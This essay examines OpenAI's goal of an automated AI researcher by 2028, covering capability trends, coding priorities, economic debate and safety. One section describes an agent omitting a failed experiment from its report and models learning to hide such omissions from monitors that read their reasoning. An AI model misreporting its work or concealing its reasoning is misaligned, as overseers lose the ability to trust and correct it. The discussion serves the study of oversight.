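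The loss also doesn't capture everything a research agent needs. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that reinforcement learning comes later and isn't reflected in the loss. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Two broader capability indices also show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that the gap between loss and capability may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

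### A test for March 2028

There are 16 months between November 2026 and March 2028, or about 4.4 doublings at METR's rate. That multiplies 27 hours by almost 22 and gives about 590 hours, or 15 working weeks. Many research projects take about that long.

This extrapolation would be a poor forecast of research ability. It describes tasks with checkable answers, at a 50% success rate, and such tasks barely test choosing experiments or abandoning bad ideas, which is where the CRUX agents failed. The result also depends heavily on the starting point and the doubling time. Starting from the roughly three hours in OpenAI's own work, the same growth leads to about 65 hours, or eight working days. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, METR's 27 hours would grow to only about 170 hours.

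OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties its safeguards to what its models can do, provides another measure. The April 2025 version sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

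GPT-6.2 Astra, the first public model that OpenAI rates "High", came out two months after the company declared the intern finished, so its public models in September had not yet reached the level of a mid-career engineer. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since interns are junior to engineers. "Critical" would be more demanding than the 2028 goal in at least one respect, because an automated researcher could be useful without being superhuman.

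A better test would be a larger version of the CRUX experiment. Outside evaluators could collect thirty unpublished projects, half of them on alignment, that each took skilled researchers about three months. The system would receive only the opening question of each project. The evaluators would log every intervention and every hour of human help. Experts who hadn't worked on the projects would then grade the system's papers and the human ones together, without knowing which were which. OpenAI would have to publish all thirty results. The evaluators should set the pass mark before the first run. It might be publishable work on half the projects, with less than two days of human time on each.

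## Why coding and AI research come first, and who objects

Pachocki ends *An Alien Mind* with OpenAI's three priorities. The first is to get through the next few years of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment. The other two are to spread the benefits of scientific and economic growth, and to give everyone a personal AGI. He calls the first "by far the most urgent", and OpenAI has given up other work for it. He writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but that automating AI and alignment research seems more pressing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) that the company cancelled Sora, its video generator, because it was short of computing power and had to focus.

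### Code lets a model act

When someone at the Sequoia event in May 2025 asked Altman whether coding was just another application, he said it was more central to OpenAI's future than that. A model that writes code can produce a program to rename 4,000 files instead of only explaining how to rename them. Altman expected models to use code to "actuate the world", according to Sequoia's transcript, mostly by calling the interfaces programs use to control each other.

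So OpenAI's interest in coding extends well beyond the work of software engineers. But a lot of software has no interface for other programs, and a model that could only write code couldn't use it. Brockman says GPT-6 Astra, which can operate a screen, keyboard and mouse, is close to a "universal connector". If he is right, this reason for putting code first is weaker than it was in 2025, because the agent can now use software that it can't control through code.

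### A program can check the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can check whether a list is in the right order, but a person has to judge a legal brief, and two lawyers may disagree. Pachocki said in *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that OpenAI had used mathematics as its guide because it is "very measurable" and the problems can get as hard as one likes. He thought it much easier to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem than whether it has written good software. His interviewer added that code can also be checked well enough for reinforcement learning.

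Brockman gives an example of why good checks matter. A month before a deadline, the team designing OpenAI's Jalapeño chip could either study the optimisations its model had found or let the model look for more. The team let the model continue because it had ways to verify that the design was still correct, which made it safer to skip reading the changes than it would be in most jobs. When the engineers later read them, they found several from their own to-do list that they would never have got to.

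Pachocki admits that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports results consistent with this. In one test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. In another, Claude has to choose the next step in a research session where the human researcher took a detour. Anthropic's best model beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The two scales aren't comparable, and Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had room to do better. But the first test is easier to measure, since it only requires timing the code, while the second needed another copy of Claude as the judge.

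Pachocki expects harder-to-check work to follow. He thinks vague tasks and very long ones are hard for much the same reason, so he wants models to learn to recognise partial progress, a skill that should carry over to medicine or law. This is plausible, but outcomes in law are less informative than in mathematics. A mistake in mathematics eventually shows up because the proof doesn't work, while a poor legal strategy may win anyway or lose for some other reason.

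### Faster research speeds up what comes after it

Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to produce a new generation of models, and each generation makes its research 25% faster. The next three generations take 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months, so the laboratory finishes four in about 35 months instead of 48. A better legal assistant brings in money but doesn't shorten the wait for its successor. Pachocki said in April 2026 that a research organisation normally tries not to focus too much on a model's immediate quality, but that models were about to drive much of the research, so their quality would largely determine how fast OpenAI could go.

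Pachocki also has a competitive reason for automating AI research first. Around 2017 OpenAI decided that it could stay at the frontier only with far more computing power than it had planned for. Pachocki now sees recursive self-improvement the same way, calling it "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that he isn't saying researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. Any laboratory can reason this way, and some do. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026, although the company says large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

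OpenAI's last reason is that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. The best evidence for this in these companies' accounts comes from Anthropic. In April 2026, it gave a team of agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents had to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

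That experiment had a numerical score, which much of alignment lacks. Pachocki sees the fundamental challenge as whether a model will keep to its values in situations unlike any in its training, and nobody has a test that settles this. If easily measured abilities improve first, an automated researcher might get good at making models more capable well before it gets good at finding out whether they are safe. Pachocki concedes that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough.

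### Will AI automate programmers' work first?

The order of OpenAI's goals shows the company's priorities, but that order isn't evidence that AI will automate software engineering well before other occupations. There is also a serious argument that these priorities are wrong.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett wrote Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* in 2025 in response to several AI leaders, including Altman, who had written in *Three Observations* that AI's effect on scientific progress might "surpass everything else". American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett credit private research and development with about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research with roughly the same, together about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings.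 The economy also spends some 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour, so an AI that can do ordinary work has a far larger market.

These figures are evidence against Altman's claim to the Sequoia audience that most lasting economic growth comes from better scientific knowledge and its use. They may somewhat understate research's contribution, because a new machine counts as capital even though somebody had to invent it. Erdil and Barnett consider whether the data miss such spillovers, but doubt that the correction could be large enough to change their conclusion. They accept that fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but don't think it would be the most valuable use of the same AI.

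They also expect AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it can take over research completely. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks an occupational survey lists for medical scientists require only abstract reasoning. The others involve physical work such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. This argument is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

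For AI research they have a different objection, which is that ideas are of little use without experiments, and experiments need chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In the formula economists usually use for this, with effort *E* and experiments *C* equally important at the start,

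output = (½*E*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (0.7 − 1)/0.7 ≈ −0.43.

If *C* stays at 1 while *E* grows without limit, the first term approaches zero and output levels off at about 5. A million automated researchers sharing today's chips would then make research at most five times as fast. An elasticity above 1 would remove this ceiling, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured.

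Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work in general, according to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. The two sides also disagree less than it may seem. In the LessWrong discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of its two authors wrote that AI will in the long run match or exceed people in virtually every kind of task. And OpenAI could accept that most of the money is in ordinary work and still believe that automated research is the fastest way to build a model that can do that work.

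### Freelance work of many kinds

The Remote Labor Index offers some evidence about work outside software. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs from 240 freelance projects worth a total of $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* (2026). The projects include architecture, animation, audio and graphic design as well as data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

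The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Part of the early rise came from better harnesses, and the overall rate doesn't show whether agents improved as much at architecture as at web apps. But people judged all of this work, and much of it has no automatic test, so the rise is evidence against a long delay between progress in code and progress in everything else.

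In October, OpenAI's own agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention. The tasks and models differ too much for a proper comparison with the index, but the result suggests that coding's lead in finished, unsupervised work is smaller than one would guess from how much code AI now writes.

There is also evidence on the other side. In January 2026 Altman acknowledged criticism that recent models had put coding ahead of writing, and said some versions of GPT-5 were strong at engineering but produced less readable long text. *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI meant to correct this. The imbalance fits Pachocki's point about measurement, although it was partly due to what OpenAI chose to work on. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's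 own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

On balance, coding has a head start, especially where good tests exist, but the argument that other computer-based work will lag far behind looks weak. That conclusion doesn't extend to physical work, and OpenAI's order of goals has little bearing on such work.

Even in software, automating the writing of code may not reduce the number of jobs. Altman said in January that what it means to be an engineer would "super change", with much less time spent writing and debugging code. He expected cheap software to increase demand for people who can tell computers what to do, because many programs would serve one person or a small group. At the same event he said OpenAI planned to slow its own hiring sharply because it could do more with fewer people. OpenAI could hire less while overall demand grows, if the new jobs are at companies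 that could never afford custom software before. Brockman says engineers are becoming managers of agents and working "harder than ever", since they lose time whenever an agent is idle. The employment evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed American jobs 19% below that of their peers, while Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring.

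### The objection that the goal is dangerous

Pachocki, who leads the research towards the 2028 goal, also explains why it worries him. OpenAI has mainly learned how its models behave in new situations by reading their reasoning. To keep that reasoning honest, OpenAI tries to reward only the outcome, without rewarding or punishing the written steps. For example, an agent in the learning-rate experiment might write that the researcher won't notice if it leaves out the failed third run, and a monitor that reads this can raise an alarm. If OpenAI punished the model for writing such sentences, the model might learn to leave out the run without mentioning it in its reasoning.

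Pachocki gives three reasons why this check is getting less reliable. Agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. The models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. They can also do more without writing down any steps. He hopes to supplement the method with monitors that look directly at activity inside the network, but expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the situation "alarming".

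The problem gets worse as tasks get longer, because a person who can read the reasoning behind an afternoon's work can hardly do the same for a system that has run hundreds of experiments over two months. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

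After a security incident involving its agents in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Some other research continued.

On 7 August OpenAI imposed a separate restriction, allowing Astra to run only in more secure environments because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total dropped by only about 2%.

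The restriction may well have kept a risky model somewhere secure, as intended, but it barely reduced the amount of training. Researchers used the freed chips to run something else, as OpenAI more or less says. A rule that slows down one model therefore doesn't necessarily slow down the laboratory, particularly if the other models are also good at AI research. OpenAI suggests that discussions of pace should cover how companies use the computing power that restrictions free up. A rule could reserve it for alignment or defence, though OpenAI doesn't propose a specific one.

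### More AI as the defence against AI

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI. In *Fortune*, Kahn calls this circular because the proposed answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He also finds it somewhat contradictory that Pachocki wants laboratories to slow down.

The charge is partly fair. A hospital whose software has a serious flaw needs to find it before an attacker does, and a strong model can help, no matter who built the attacker's model. Brockman describes a period in which defenders have the best models before attackers get them, and says OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. This is a good argument for using current models on defence right away. But the same argument would justify building new models indefinitely, because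 each one creates new dangers and a need for the next.

Pachocki seems aware of this, and writes that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He proposes that laboratories point their automated research at alignment and monitoring, and coordinate to slow down whenever the evidence of safety falls behind. Auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce minimum safety standards for further development. He doesn't want to stop capability research altogether, partly because past safety methods grew out of it. For example, researchers could only read a model's reasoning once reasoning models existed.

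OpenAI can do the first part alone but not the second. Until other companies agree to slow down, OpenAI has a strong reason to carry on, because Pachocki believes automated research is the only way to stay at the frontier. He promises that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary, which by his own reasoning would mean falling behind. The two-week pause is some evidence that OpenAI will accept a short delay, but little evidence about whether it would accept a year-long one.

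### The 2028 goal since September

OpenAI's latest direct statement on the target date appears to be from 6 September, when it reported "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but gave no measure of that progress. The success rates it published in November and its "High" rating for GPT-6.2 Astra are relevant to the goal, but neither defines it.

In the September announcement, OpenAI also conceded that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and wrote that whether to proceed must depend on human control and informed democratic choices. It wants the law to require AI companies to track their progress publicly, and says it will keep publishing its own figures regardless. But it didn't tie the March 2028 date to any particular safety result, so outsiders can't tell what finding would lead it to postpone.
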